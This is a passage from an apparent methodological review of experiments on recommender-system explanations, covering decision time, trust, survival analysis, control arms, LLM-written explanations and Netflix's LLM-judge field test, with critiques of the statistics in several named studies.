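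Based on the model's person and item terms, someone one standard deviation slower than average took about 1.5 times as long to decide, while a task one standard deviation harder took only about 1.1 times as long. The variation the model could not account for was larger than either, a factor of about 2 between one decision and another. This much noise makes a small effect of explanations hard to detect.

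The paper reports that the second decision time increases by 26% for every doubling of the first, but this may be a misreading of a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, as the other figures suggest, the second time increases by 26% when the first grows by a factor of 2.72, and by about 18% when the first doubles.

The right average depends on the question, and reporting only one can hide an opposite result. Suppose five subscribers with explanations take 6, 8, 10, 13 and 180 seconds to choose, compared with the earlier 8, 10, 12, 15 and 120 without. The median falls from 12 to 10 seconds and the geometric mean from 17.7 to 16.2, but the mean rises from 33 to 43.4. Most people chose faster with explanations, but the group spent more time in total.

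### Sessions that end without a choice

Some subscribers browse and leave without playing anything, so they have no decision time. The table shows why excluding them is a mistake, using invented figures for two groups. In both groups, everyone who has not chosen within five minutes leaves.

| Time since opening the screen | Have pressed play, without explanations | Have pressed play, with explanations |
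| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 20% | 25% |
| 60 seconds | 40% | 40% |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 50% |

Among people who chose a film, the median time is 60 seconds without explanations and 30 seconds with them. The median is lower with explanations because they drove away people who would otherwise have found something after a minute or two. Reporting only the medians would therefore make it look as if explanations had halved decision time.

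Sometimes researchers know only that a decision would have taken longer than a certain time, for example because the connection dropped after 40 seconds of browsing. Statisticians call such a time censored. Survival analysis uses this partial information.

Suppose three subscribers press play after 10, 30 and 50 seconds, while two others lose their connection after 20 and 40. The standard Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share still browsing each time someone chooses:

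- At 10 seconds, one of five people chooses, so 80% are still browsing.
- At 30 seconds, one of the three people left in the record chooses, so the share is 80% × 2/3, or 53%.
- At 50 seconds, the only person left chooses, so the share is 0%.

The share first falls below half at 50 seconds, so that is the estimated median. Without the two interrupted sessions, the median would have been 30 seconds.

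This method assumes that people who left before choosing would have gone on to choose at the same rate as those who stayed. That is plausible when someone loses their connection, but not when they close the app because nothing appeals to them. Researchers should treat leaving as a separate outcome and report the share of each group that had chosen, and the share that had left, by a given time.

Participants drop out of laboratory studies as well. In the hotel study, 243 people started and 109 finished, so its decision times cover only the minority who completed it.

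### Faster choices and better choices

An explanation can shorten a session by saving a search, as when "fine for children" spares a parent from opening the details page. It can also shorten a session by persuading the subscriber to choose the first film she sees, or lengthen it by adding text to read. Decision time alone doesn't show whether a shorter session came from a saved search or from persuasion, so it means little unless researchers also report how good the decisions were.

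For films, even a large change in decision time is small compared with the time lost to a bad choice. For example, a subscriber might watch 20 minutes of a film she dislikes before giving up.

| | Time to choose | Films she dislikes | Average time lost on disliked films | Total per choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 60 seconds | 30% | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Persuasive explanations | 45 seconds | 40% | 8 minutes | 8 minutes 45 seconds |
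| Informative explanations | 70 seconds | 20% | 4 minutes | 5 minutes 10 seconds |

The persuasive explanations produce the shortest decision time but are the worst of the three for the subscriber. She takes 10 seconds longer to decide with the informative ones, but they save her two minutes.

Spending longer on an explanation doesn't guarantee that people will judge the AI's answer better, though. In the drop-out study, text explanations took the longest and were also the most convincing. Among people with no experience of AI who saw them, 77% switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong, but 73% also switched when it was wrong and they had been right.

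Final decisions in that study were correct 75% of the time when people took under 2 seconds and 67% when they took over 20. People probably spent longer on the harder cases, so this difference is not evidence that hurrying helps. To find out whether time pressure harms or helps, researchers would need to assign it at random.

Radensky, Downey and colleagues report a similar pattern for a research-paper recommender in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*. Half the participants used it twice, once with an explanation of each recommendation and once with an explanation of the whole feed. The other half used it with both kinds together. On one of two topics, people with both explanations took longer to pick out irrelevant papers than people with only one, but were not significantly more accurate. This is weak evidence, since only 22 people worked on that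 topic, the researchers had not planned to analyse time, and the other topic showed no such difference. The result fits the idea that a second explanation gives people more to read whether or not they need it.

### Perceived effort and measured time

The effort people feel they spent on a choice can change even when their decision time does not. The clearest example is an experiment in *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces* (2006) by Pu and Chen, who later helped to develop the ResQue questionnaire.

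Pu and Chen's 72 participants each used two shopping interfaces, one for laptops and one for digital cameras. Both displayed 25 real products under invented brand names, with the most popular one at the top. In the "why" list, the other 24 appeared in a single ranked column, and a pop-up note explained how each compared with the most popular product. The organised view sorted those 24 into four groups, each under a heading that described a trade-off, such as a lower price and a faster processor but more weight. Pu and Chen varied which interface came first and which product went with it, so practice and product type should not favour either interface.

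Participants picked the product they would buy and then answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | "Why" list | Organised view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived competence | 2.75 | 3.31 |
| Intention to return | 2.67 | 3.27 |
| Perceived effort | 3.10 | 2.54 |
| Mean completion time | 2.60 minutes | 2.62 minutes |
| Median completion time | 2.18 minutes | 2.13 minutes |

The organised view did significantly better on all three ratings, but completion time hardly differed. The mean time was slightly shorter with the "why" list, while the median was slightly shorter with the organised view. Times varied between people with a standard deviation of about 1.7 minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-second difference.

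Completion time was also almost uncorrelated with perceived competence (−0.02) and perceived effort (0.07). One reason may be that people who enjoy comparing laptops can spend longer on it and still find it easier than people who dislike shopping. A better test would check whether each person reported more effort with the interface that took them longer.

Pu and Chen present perceived competence as part of trust, but they measured it by asking whether people felt comfortable using the interface and could compare products efficiently, which is closer to usability. Ratings of competence and effort correlated at −0.83, so they may largely reflect one overall impression. Pu and Chen also told participants at the start that they would be judging which interface was more helpful.

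Both interfaces contained explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations raise trust or save time compared with having none. The interfaces also differed in layout, in the wording of the explanations and in whether people had to open a pop-up to read them. The comparison does show that the way a shop arranges and explains its products can make choosing feel easier without making it measurably faster. The experiment did not measure whether people chose better products.

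The hotel study found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Participants rated a list of pros and cons as more useful than a chart of guests' ratings, but they took an average of 5.6 minutes to decide with the list and 4.7 with the chart. The difference was not statistically significant, and Jugovac and colleagues conclude that pros and cons did not reduce efficiency. That conclusion is too strong, because times varied so widely that the study could have missed a real slowdown of a minute.

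### The same explanation can be fast or slow

Two experiments on tag clouds show how much findings about decision speed depend on what is being compared. A tag cloud is a block of words that describe an item, with the more important words in larger type.

In *Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds* (2011), Gedikli, Ge and Jannach tested three ways of explaining film recommendations on 19 people. The first was a table of 20 keywords with a number for each one's importance, the second was a plain tag cloud, and the third was a personalised cloud that coloured words blue if the user was likely to see them as good points and red if bad. The researchers hid each film's title and timed how long people took to rate the film from the explanation alone. Later, participants read detailed information about each film and rated it again.

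| | Keyword table | Tag cloud | Personalised tag cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean time to rate a film | 30.7 seconds | 13.5 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| First rating minus second rating | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Satisfaction (0.5 to 5) | 1.87 | 3.74 | 3.87 |

People took less than half as long with either tag cloud as with the keyword table, and their first ratings were closer to their later ones. The table made people underrate films by almost half a point on average. The personalised cloud did slightly better than the plain one throughout, but the difference in time was not statistically significant.

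The paper calls the experiment between-subjects, but every participant saw all three explanations. Each person judged the same film with all three, so someone who had already rated it from the table might recognise it in the cloud. Random ordering spreads this advantage evenly across the explanations but doesn't remove it. The timing comparison uses 60 sets of times from only 19 people, and treating these sets as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

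Participants saw only the explanation, with no title or poster, so the experiment measured how quickly people can form an opinion from an explanation alone. On a real home screen, they could ignore the explanation and look at the poster. The result supports replacing a dense table with a tag cloud, but it does not show whether a tag cloud is faster than no explanation.

In 2014, the same three researchers published a larger comparison of ten explanation types. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, 2019) describes it in detail. Each of the 105 participants saw only one type, which kept them from meeting the same film in several forms but left only about ten people per type. As before, they rated films from the explanation alone, then again after seeing full details and a trailer.

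This time, people took significantly longer with tag clouds than with the other explanations. Tag clouds had been quick compared with a 20-row table, but some of the explanations here gave little more than a number, such as the film's average rating, which takes only a moment to read.

Tag clouds were also among the most effective explanations, with almost no average difference between first and second ratings, so a company that judged explanations by speed alone might have dropped one of the most accurate. A count of how many users had given the film at least four stars led people to overrate films more than any other explanation did.

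The personalised cloud also received the highest satisfaction ratings, though most of the differences were too small to be significant. The researchers therefore recommend that designers not aim mainly for speed, since users seem willing to spend time on explanations that help them. That advice is sensible for films, but laboratory participants have set aside time for the study, and subscribers with other demands on their time may be less patient.

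### A search engine that explained its ranking

One experiment did find that explanations saved time, though it concerned search and not recommendation. Ramos and Eickhoff (2020), in *Search Result Explanations Improve Efficiency and Trust*, asked online workers to research a question about high-speed aircraft and then pass a quiz. Three groups of 50 saw different result pages:

- titles only, with an average time of 85.9 seconds
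- titles and abstracts, 70.7 seconds
- titles, abstracts and coloured bars that showed how much each search word had contributed to a result's rank, 67.6 seconds.

The faster groups did about as well on the quiz as the slowest group. The effect of the bars is the difference between the last two groups, 3.1 seconds, or 4%. Most of the 18-second gap between the slowest and fastest groups came from adding abstracts, which describe a document without explaining its rank.

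Ramos and Eickhoff report that the group with bars was significantly faster than both other groups, but not how much the times varied within each group. They also excluded people who failed the quiz four times. If the bars affected who failed, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

The evidence on trust is mixed. People who saw the bars agreed more that a result's rank matched how trustworthy it was than people who saw titles and abstracts, but not significantly more than people who saw only titles. They were not significantly more likely to consider the results true. They reported less frustration and were more likely to say that transparency had helped them find documents quickly. Their measured times were also shorter, whereas Pu and Chen's participants felt they had saved effort but showed no saving in measured time.

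### Explanations written by language models

Language models can easily write a fluent explanation for every item, but many are long. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a stricter format would reduce the time people spend reading them. Its 44 participants watched short videos of everyday activities, imagining they were wearing the camera. An AI assistant on a simulated smartwatch then recommended an action, such as opening a playlist, and participants accepted or dismissed it. The study measured decision time from the end of the video to that choice.

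Each participant tried four versions. The first had no explanation, and the second had a paragraph of ordinary text. The third replaced the paragraph with four short labelled items: the user's goal, activity, location and the object in use. The fourth showed these items automatically when the AI was unsure and otherwise hid them behind a button.

With this assistant, all three kinds of explanation made people take longer to choose. The short items added only about 40% as much time as the paragraph but raised trust by about the same amount (0.45 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.41). They also increased the acceptance rate by about 7 percentage points over no explanation, which the paragraph did not.

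Hiding the explanation behind a button worked less well than expected. It added more time on average than always showing the short items, though the paper does not report a significant difference between the two. It also did not significantly increase trust compared with giving no explanation. Thirty participants disliked the extra effort. A film service that hides its reasons behind a "why this?" link to keep the screen tidy may face the same complaint.

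Wang and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted the right recommendations. Marusich and colleagues used tasks with correct answers, so they could measure accuracy. They compared the AI's prediction alone with the same prediction plus a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly across the four conditions. People who saw explanations followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

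Their exploratory analyses also suggest that the more persuasive explanations slowed people's responses and made it harder for them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The timer excluded the seconds in which the explanation was appearing, and the explanations were of similar length, so extra words are unlikely to account for the slowdown. Perhaps people needed time to weigh a confident argument against conflicting facts in the table.

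## Controlled experiments with and without explanations

An experiment on explanations measures the difference between two displays, so what the control arm sees determines which question the experiment answers.

### What the control arm sees

To test an explanation such as "Because you liked three other slow crime dramas", the service could compare it with four other displays.

| Comparison display | Example | Question it answers |
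| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | (title and poster only) | What changes if the service adds this sentence? |
| Item description of equal length | "A retired detective looks into a small-town theft" | Does a reason do more than a plain description? |
| Placebo | "Our system selected this film for you" | Does the content of the reason matter? |
| Rival explanation | "People who rate films as you do liked this one" | Which reason works better? |

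Suppose average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, is 4.0 with no text, 4.3 with the description and 4.4 with the reason. The relevant gain from showing the reason is 0.4 for a service that currently shows no text and 0.1 for one that already shows descriptions.

Comparing an explanation with a plain item description is a demanding test because the description also helps people choose. In Balog and Radlinski's study, a plain synopsis did about as well on trust as the best explanations. Detecting small differences also requires large samples. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 1, an experiment needs about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4, but about 1,600 per group for a difference of 0.1.

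The length of an explanation can by itself affect how people rate it. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 216 people rate explanations of film recommendations. Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.46 between word count and rating. The lowest-rated kind of explanation was also the shortest, at about 28 words, so its content may not have been the reason for its low ratings.

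The film service could separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of text length by using four arms: a short description, a short reason, a long description and a long reason. Comparing reasons with descriptions of the same length measures the first effect, and comparing long texts with short ones measures the second. Longer texts usually contain more information, so the service still could not tell whether people value the extra facts or just the look of a fuller answer.

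Explanations can also change the layout. If a line of text under each title leaves room for 15 films on the first screen instead of 20, subscribers may choose faster because they have fewer films to consider. To isolate the effect of the explanation itself, the service should leave the same space blank in the control arm. No service would launch a screen with such gaps, though, so to predict the effect of a launch, it should compare the new screen with its current one.

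### Pictures, words and repeated comparisons

In *Visual or Textual*, Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the information in explanations constant while changing the format. Their educational recommender suggests videos and articles about concepts that a student has marked as not understood, and explains each suggestion by its similarity to those concepts. One version shows the similarity with coloured bands, bar charts and a word cloud, and the other gives the same figures in text. All 54 participants used both versions, in random order.

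| Average rating | Text | Visual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.98 |
| Transparency (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.94 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 5.64 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.21 |

Only the differences in trust and satisfaction were statistically significant. Their effect sizes (*r* = 0.36 and 0.35) are moderate by the usual convention.

The two versions contained the same information, but the coloured bands were visible at once, while readers of the text had to press a "Show Similarity" button. The visual version may have done better because it required one less click. In interviews, 46 people preferred the visual version overall, but only 23 said it gave them more trust. Eighteen said the formats were equal for trust, and 11 chose the text.

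Ain and colleagues also conclude that the visual version led to faster decisions and more appropriate trust. They did not time decisions or test whether participants rejected bad recommendations, so the experiment supports neither conclusion. It also had no condition without explanations.

The within-subjects design allowed a small sample. The researchers calculated that 54 people would give a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, whereas using a separate group for each format would have required about 210. In general, if people's scores for two versions have a correlation of *ρ*, a within-subjects experiment needs (1 − *ρ*)/2 times as many people as a between-subjects one, or a quarter as many when the correlation is 0.5.

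The disadvantage is that the effects of one version can carry over to the next, and randomizing the order does not always cancel this out. Suppose an explanation raises trust from 4.0 to 4.4, and people who see it first keep half of that gain after it is removed. They then score 4.2 without it, while people who start without it score 4.0. The average without explanations is 4.1, so the measured effect is 0.3 instead of 0.4. Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing only the first version each person saw, but this loses the advantage in sample size. Ain and colleagues found no significant effect of order, but with only about 27 people starting on each version, this is weak evidence that there was none.

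People who see every version can also guess what the study is about. This is one reason Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) used separate groups in *From latent factors to language*. A useful compromise is to show each person only one kind of explanation, but for several films. This averages out differences between films without revealing the other kinds. The analysis then has to account for several ratings coming from the same person.

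### Invented recommendations and unusual participants

Researchers often invent both the recommendations and the explanations, which gives them control because every participant can see the same films with the same reasons. But participants cannot check a reason against their own taste if it describes someone else's.

In the experiment by Wardatzky and colleagues, participants imagined being a viewer who had recently watched three given films, and rated explanations written for that viewer. The highest-rated explanations came from a language model given no information about the viewer's history or how the recommender worked, so it made up both. A real subscriber who hates musicals would probably notice if the service claimed she loved them. Ratings from people playing a role may therefore overstate how convincing false explanations would be on a live service.

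The participants are often unlike the users of a real service. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 124 papers from 2017 to 2022, which contained 158 user studies of recommender explanations. Researchers mostly recruited through crowdsourcing websites and universities. The typical participant was in their twenties or thirties, well educated and familiar with recommenders. Of the 7,646 participants whose country was known, 44% lived in the United States. Children, older people and people without a degree were rare, as were participants from Africa, South America and Eastern Europe.

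A randomised experiment on such a sample can still measure the effect correctly for the people in it, but the result may not apply to others. A student who uses three streaming services may immediately understand "because you watched", while someone who doesn't know that software picks the films may find it puzzling or intrusive.

Most studies recorded some facts about their participants, but few checked whether these facts made a difference. For example, 114 studies recorded age and only four analysed it, while 74 recorded location and one analysed it. Of the 24 results the survey found on whether a personal characteristic changed an explanation's effect on trust, 12 showed an influence. For efficiency, four of 12 did. These counts combine different characteristics and explanations, so they are weak evidence about any single characteristic or explanation.

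Wardatzky and colleagues recommend analysing user characteristics more often, which would help detect explanations that work on average but put some people off. But testing many characteristics produces false positives. Ain and colleagues tested ten characteristics, such as conscientiousness and technical expertise, against each of their four ratings. Four of these 40 combinations were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. All four were only just significant, so a new study would need to confirm them before they could justify giving different explanations to different people.

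### Choices with something at stake

The best explanation may depend on what a user could lose. Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2018), in *Providing Explanations for Recommendations in Reciprocal Environments*, compared two kinds of explanation in online dating, where the recommended person can reject the user. A one-sided explanation covers only why the user might like the other person, for example because he is tall and an artist. A reciprocal explanation also covers why he might like the user.

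In the first experiment, participants rated five recommended profiles on a simulated dating site and risked nothing. In the second, they decided whether to message each person and earned money according to their score. They gained three to four points for a positive reply and lost three for a rejection. If they didn't write, their score did not change. The third experiment took place on a real dating app.

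| Experiment | Participants | Measure | One-sided | Reciprocal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cost | 59 | Relevance of profiles (1 to 5) | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| No cost | 59 | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.22 |
| Points at stake | 67 | Messages sent, out of 5 | 2.83 | 3.49 |
| Points at stake | 67 | Trust (1 to 5) | 2.93 | 3.38 |
| Dating app | 161 | Share of viewed profiles messaged | 36% | 53% |

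One-sided explanations did better when users lost nothing by making a choice, and reciprocal ones did better when users lost something if they were rejected. This makes sense, because knowing whether the other person is likely to reply helps only if the user has something to lose from a refusal. If the film service tests explanations on free films, the results may not apply to rentals, because subscribers may want more evidence that a film is worth watching when they have to pay for it.

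The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks in the table. Kleinerman and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the free or the costly task, and they measured acceptance differently in the two tasks. They report the second difference in trust as significant, but an ordinary two-sided test using their averages and standard deviations gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. A better experiment would randomly vary both the explanation and the cost.

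On the app, the reciprocal explanation told users that the other person was likely to reply positively. That could encourage people to write whether or not it was true, so the higher rate of messages is not evidence of better matches. The effect was significant for women (38% compared with 24%) but not for men (64% compared with 55%). This does not show that women and men reacted differently, because the sample is too small to distinguish a gain of 14 percentage points from one of 9.

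### Explanations that mention films you have seen

Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to recommend films and explain the recommendations. Participants in the United States ticked films they had already seen, and a computer then randomly assigned them to one of three arms. One arm saw no explanations. The second saw generic explanations, which praised the film without mentioning the participant's history. The third saw contextualised explanations, which linked the recommended film to films the participant had seen. Both kinds of explanation were similar in length and limited to 100 words.

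The 759 participants rated up to ten films each on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers combined eight of the questions into three scores. The "cognitive" score averages transparency, trust and scrutability. The "affective" score covers persuasiveness and satisfaction, and the "utilitarian" score covers effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness. Participants also answered a separate question about how willing they were to watch the film.

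The last column of the table comes from a statistical model that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person and for differences between people, such as age. The 95% intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Score | None | Generic | Contextualised | Contextualised compared with none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 | +0.42 (0.22 to 0.62) |
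| Affective | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 | +0.17 (−0.03 to 0.36) |
| Utilitarian | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 | +0.17 (−0.03 to 0.36) |
| Willingness to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 | +0.28 (0.03 to 0.53) |

Feng and colleagues also ran a simpler test that treats all 2,740 ratings as separate, and in that test contextualised explanations beat no explanations on all four scores. The model is more reliable, and it supports an improvement only in the cognitive score and willingness to watch. The paper's conclusion that these explanations also meet affective needs is therefore too strong.

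The measured benefit of contextualised explanations for willingness to watch depended on what they were compared with. In the model, they scored 0.51 points higher than generic explanations but only 0.28 points higher than no explanation, because generic explanations scored slightly lower than no explanation. An experiment that compared only the two kinds of explanation would have made the benefit look almost twice as large.

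The experiment is less informative about trust and decision time. The cognitive score could rise because people understood the recommendations better, even if they trusted them no more. The experiment measured efficiency by asking participants whether the text helped them decide faster, without timing their decisions.

People in the control arm also answered the trust question, which was whether "the text helps me to trust the recommendation". They were probably judging the plot summary, which the language model had to write for every film. Their average cognitive score of 4.94 is well above the middle of the scale, so a short summary may already provide much of what people want from an explanation.

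The researchers excluded 642 of the 1,401 people who completed the survey, for reasons such as failing an attention check or admitting to answering at random. Strict exclusions remove careless answers, but some of these checks came after participants had seen the explanations. If long explanations made more people lose patience and fail the checks, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable. Researchers can avoid this by checking attention before random assignment, or by also reporting the results for everyone.

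Feng and colleagues also report that ratings rose with the number of past films used to calculate a recommendation, and take this as a sign that more context makes a better explanation. But this estimate pools all three arms, two of which never mentioned past films. People with more past films in the calculation had also seen more of the earlier suggestions and so received different films, which may be why their ratings were higher.

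A replication used 140 people and a different language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its results were mostly in the same direction as the original's, though some were not significant. With so few people, the standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large, so even an effect of 0.42 would often fail to reach significance. The replication mildly supports the main result and offers some evidence that it does not depend on one language model.

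### True reasons and familiar ones

The algorithm that Manderlier and colleagues studied is simple enough to explain truthfully. It represents each viewer as a mixture of five types, such as the "thrill seeker" and the "thought provoker", and predicts how each type would rate every film. If a viewer is 70% thrill seeker and 30% thought provoker, and these types would rate a film 5 and 3 respectively, the viewer's predicted rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4.

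The researchers collected ten film ratings from each of 440 students and staff at a Belgian university and used these ratings and a large public dataset to make real recommendations. Of the 440 participants, 326 returned to judge three recommended films each. One group saw only a synopsis. The other three groups saw two-sentence explanations written by a language model, based on the viewer's mixture of types, on films the viewer had liked, or on both.

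The four groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked the recommended films (*p* = 0.64). The median rating was already 4 out of 5 without explanations, which left little room for improvement.

The experiment cannot show whether explanations raise trust compared with a synopsis, because the researchers gave the trust statement, which began "Thanks to the explanation, I trust the system more", only to people who had seen an explanation. Trust did not differ significantly among the three groups with explanations (*p* = 0.08). The paper also suggests that explanations may make people more willing to watch a film, but the statement about this had no comparison group either.

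There were some differences in the other ratings:

- People found explanations based on films they had liked more transparent than those based on viewer types, although only the second kind reflected how the algorithm worked.
- Explanations that combined both sources were less satisfying than either of the others. Some people could not see the connection between the films they mentioned.

All of these differences were small or negligible as measured by Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random rating from one group is higher than a random rating from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. A value below 0.33 is usually considered small. The differences may also be less certain than they look. The paper states that random assignment makes the observations independent, but it does not make three ratings by the same person independent of each other.

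The transparency result points to a risk for any service that picks explanations by their ratings. An explanation can feel clear because it mentions a familiar film, even if that film had little to do with the recommendation. Users can't check this themselves, so a service that wants to explain its recommendations honestly has to check the explanations against the algorithm.

### Language models as raters

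If language models could predict how people rate explanations, researchers could test hundreds of explanations cheaply. Wardatzky and colleagues investigated this with 18 kinds of explanation, all written by one language model from different instructions. Fourteen language models rated them for satisfaction, scrutability, transparency, understanding, persuasiveness and the quality of the recommendation. The 216 human participants rated a selection of explanations from five of the kinds, and each person saw only one kind.

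| Information given to the model that wrote the explanation | People's average | Models' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write for a lay reader, aim for transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the viewer's history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Write for a lay reader, plus the viewer's history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| The viewer's history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's actual reason only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

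People and models both ranked the actual reason last among the kinds of explanation. They disagreed about which kind was best, but the top four were so close that their order means little. For individual explanations, the model that best matched people's ratings had a moderate rank correlation with them, about 0.41. Larger models generally did better than small ones.

The models rated the best kind of explanation 0.94 points above the worst, while people rated it only 0.51 points above. A company that relied on the models would expect almost twice the real improvement from replacing the short, true reason with a longer text that the language model had partly made up.

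The models' ratings also varied less than people's. For some of the short explanations, the standard deviation was 0.55 for the models and 1.26 for people. A researcher who used the models' figure to plan a study would recruit only about a fifth of the people needed. Running the models again doesn't help, because the extra ratings don't show how much real users differ.

Language models can therefore help pick a few promising explanations from many, but they cannot replace participants in a test of trust or decision time. The study measured neither, and a model does not bear the consequences of a bad choice. The 14 models tested did not include the strongest ones available by late 2026, and newer models may agree with people more closely. But models that predict people's ratings better would still reproduce the weaknesses of those ratings, such as a preference for longer texts and a failure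 to notice false ones.

### What pooled studies can add

In a meta-analysis of 90 studies, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) found an average correlation of 0.20 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.22. They call this moderate, but by the usual rule of thumb it lies between small (0.1) and medium (0.3). Differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. If all the studies had compared two equally sized groups, with and without explanations, the correlation would correspond to a gain in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations.

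Not all the studies were of this kind, and Atf and Lewis did not require random assignment. A correlation between explainability and trust can also come from a survey in which the same people rate both. Someone who likes a system tends to rate it as both clear and trustworthy, which produces a correlation even if explanations have no effect.

The narrow interval describes only the average correlation across studies. The method behind it allows the true correlation to differ between studies, and gives an interval about twice as wide as a method that assumes the same correlation in all of them. If the studies were about equal in size, this difference in width implies that the true correlation ranges from roughly 0 to 0.4, depending on the setting. More explainable systems may therefore be no more trusted than others in some settings.

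The average is a poor guide to recommenders because the studies cover AI in general, including systems for medical and other decisions that have right answers and serious consequences. The search also required the word "explainability", so it probably missed many recommender studies that use "explanation" or "transparency" instead. Manderlier and colleagues cite a separate review of 97 user studies of explainable AI, which found that explanations generally improved people's sense of understanding but had inconsistent effects on trust and usability.

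Wardatzky and colleagues considered a meta-analysis of recommender explanations but found the studies too different to combine. For example, some measured effectiveness by asking people how effective an explanation was, and others by how good people's decisions were. Only one of the 124 papers repeated an earlier study. Unlike the original study, it found a link between extraversion and how persuasive people found the explanations. However, its participants were from India and mostly men, while those in the original were from other countries and mostly women.

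## Field experiments on live platforms

On a live platform, users choose for their own purposes, get recommendations based on their own history, and lose time or money if they choose badly. Companies run randomised experiments, called A/B tests, on these platforms. Xu, Awadallah and colleagues observed in *Understanding User Behavior For Document Recommendation* (2020) that only a few studies had tested explanations this way. Most studies had instead shown explanations to participants in an artificial setting and asked for ratings.

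Live tests also include the effects of habit. Someone who has subscribed to a film service for three years may scroll past most explanations, while a laboratory participant who has to rate an explanation will probably read it. A test that runs for several weeks also gives the novelty of the explanations time to wear off and users time to notice if the explanations mislead them.

Companies running field experiments rarely interrupt customers to ask about trust, so they usually have only logs. They also tend to test a finished feature that changes the text and layout together, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a result.

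### What clicks, opens and plays count

A click or an open means an item looked interesting enough to try, and a play means someone started it. None of these shows whether the person finished or liked it. Fewer clicks can be a good sign if explanations save people from opening the details page.

The result can also depend on what researchers divide by. Suppose subscribers without explanations average 10 visits to the film service and 3 plays a month, while subscribers with explanations average 15 visits and 4 plays. Explanations have then raised plays per subscriber but lowered plays per visit from 0.30 to 0.27. Dividing by the number of subscribers assigned to each group is safer, because explanations cannot change that number.

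If the service shows explanations for half of its films and those films gain plays, subscribers may be choosing them over the other films rather than watching more overall. Comparing total plays between randomly assigned groups of subscribers avoids this problem.

### Small gains among tens of millions of users

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week test on Netflix's mobile app that compared showing explanations with showing none, across tens of millions of members. Each explanation linked a recommended title to something the member had watched before, for example by describing a holiday romance as "much like *My Secret Santa*".

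A language model wrote the explanations, and a second, the judge, checked them against three requirements. Netflix keeps the exact requirements confidential, but it wanted explanations to be accurate, specific to the title and free of offensive content. If an explanation failed, the first model rewrote it using the judge's reason, up to three times. Over 75% of explanations eventually passed, and Netflix dropped the rest. Another model then picked the explanation that best suited each member.

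Kong and colleagues tuned the judge on explanations that people had labelled as good or bad. They gave three times as much weight to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones, because members would see any bad explanation that got through, while a good one that failed could be rewritten. During the test, human raters checked about 300 explanations a week. The judge's agreement with the majority of raters stayed within a range the team had set based on how much the raters disagreed with each other. The raters still found some poor explanations, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultures.

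The results therefore apply to explanations that passed a quality check. A service that showed members every explanation its language model wrote might do worse, especially with a weaker model. In a separate trial of four models, fewer than half of the weakest model's explanations passed even after 12 rewrites.

Compared with the control arm, members with explanations watched 0.2% more content that was new to them and had 0.3% more sessions in which they successfully played something. Both differences are relative and were statistically significant (*p* < 0.05). If 600 of every 1,000 sessions in the control arm ended with a play, for example, a 0.3% increase would bring the number to about 602.

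Kong and colleagues interpret the second result as "reduced browse friction", but they report neither decision time nor trust. Explanations may have helped members find a suitable title with less effort, or members may have spent longer reading and then started something that the explanation made sound better than it was. More sessions could end with a play even if the average time to a play rose, for example from 60 seconds to 63.

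The other result, that members watched more unfamiliar titles, has a similar limitation. This is good for members if they enjoy the titles, but the paper gives no ratings or completion rates. It reports that no members complained about the quality of the explanations, but this is weak evidence because few people are likely to contact Netflix about one sentence.

The paper reports only the two outcomes that Netflix considered most relevant to finding new content. That choice may have been reasonable, but without the full list of outcomes or confidence intervals, readers cannot tell how likely the results are to be due to chance. The test is good evidence that checked explanations did not greatly reduce successful browsing on mobile, and moderate evidence that they slightly increased it.

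### Wanting reasons and reading them

A 2017 study of Blendle, a Dutch news service, compared what users said they wanted with what they did. Blendle gave each user a personalised selection of articles every day. Users either subscribed or paid for single articles, and could ask for a refund if an article disappointed them.

ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues (2017), in *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?*, emailed a survey to 541 users and received 120 replies. They asked whether users would find it useful to know more about why Blendle had chosen an article for them.

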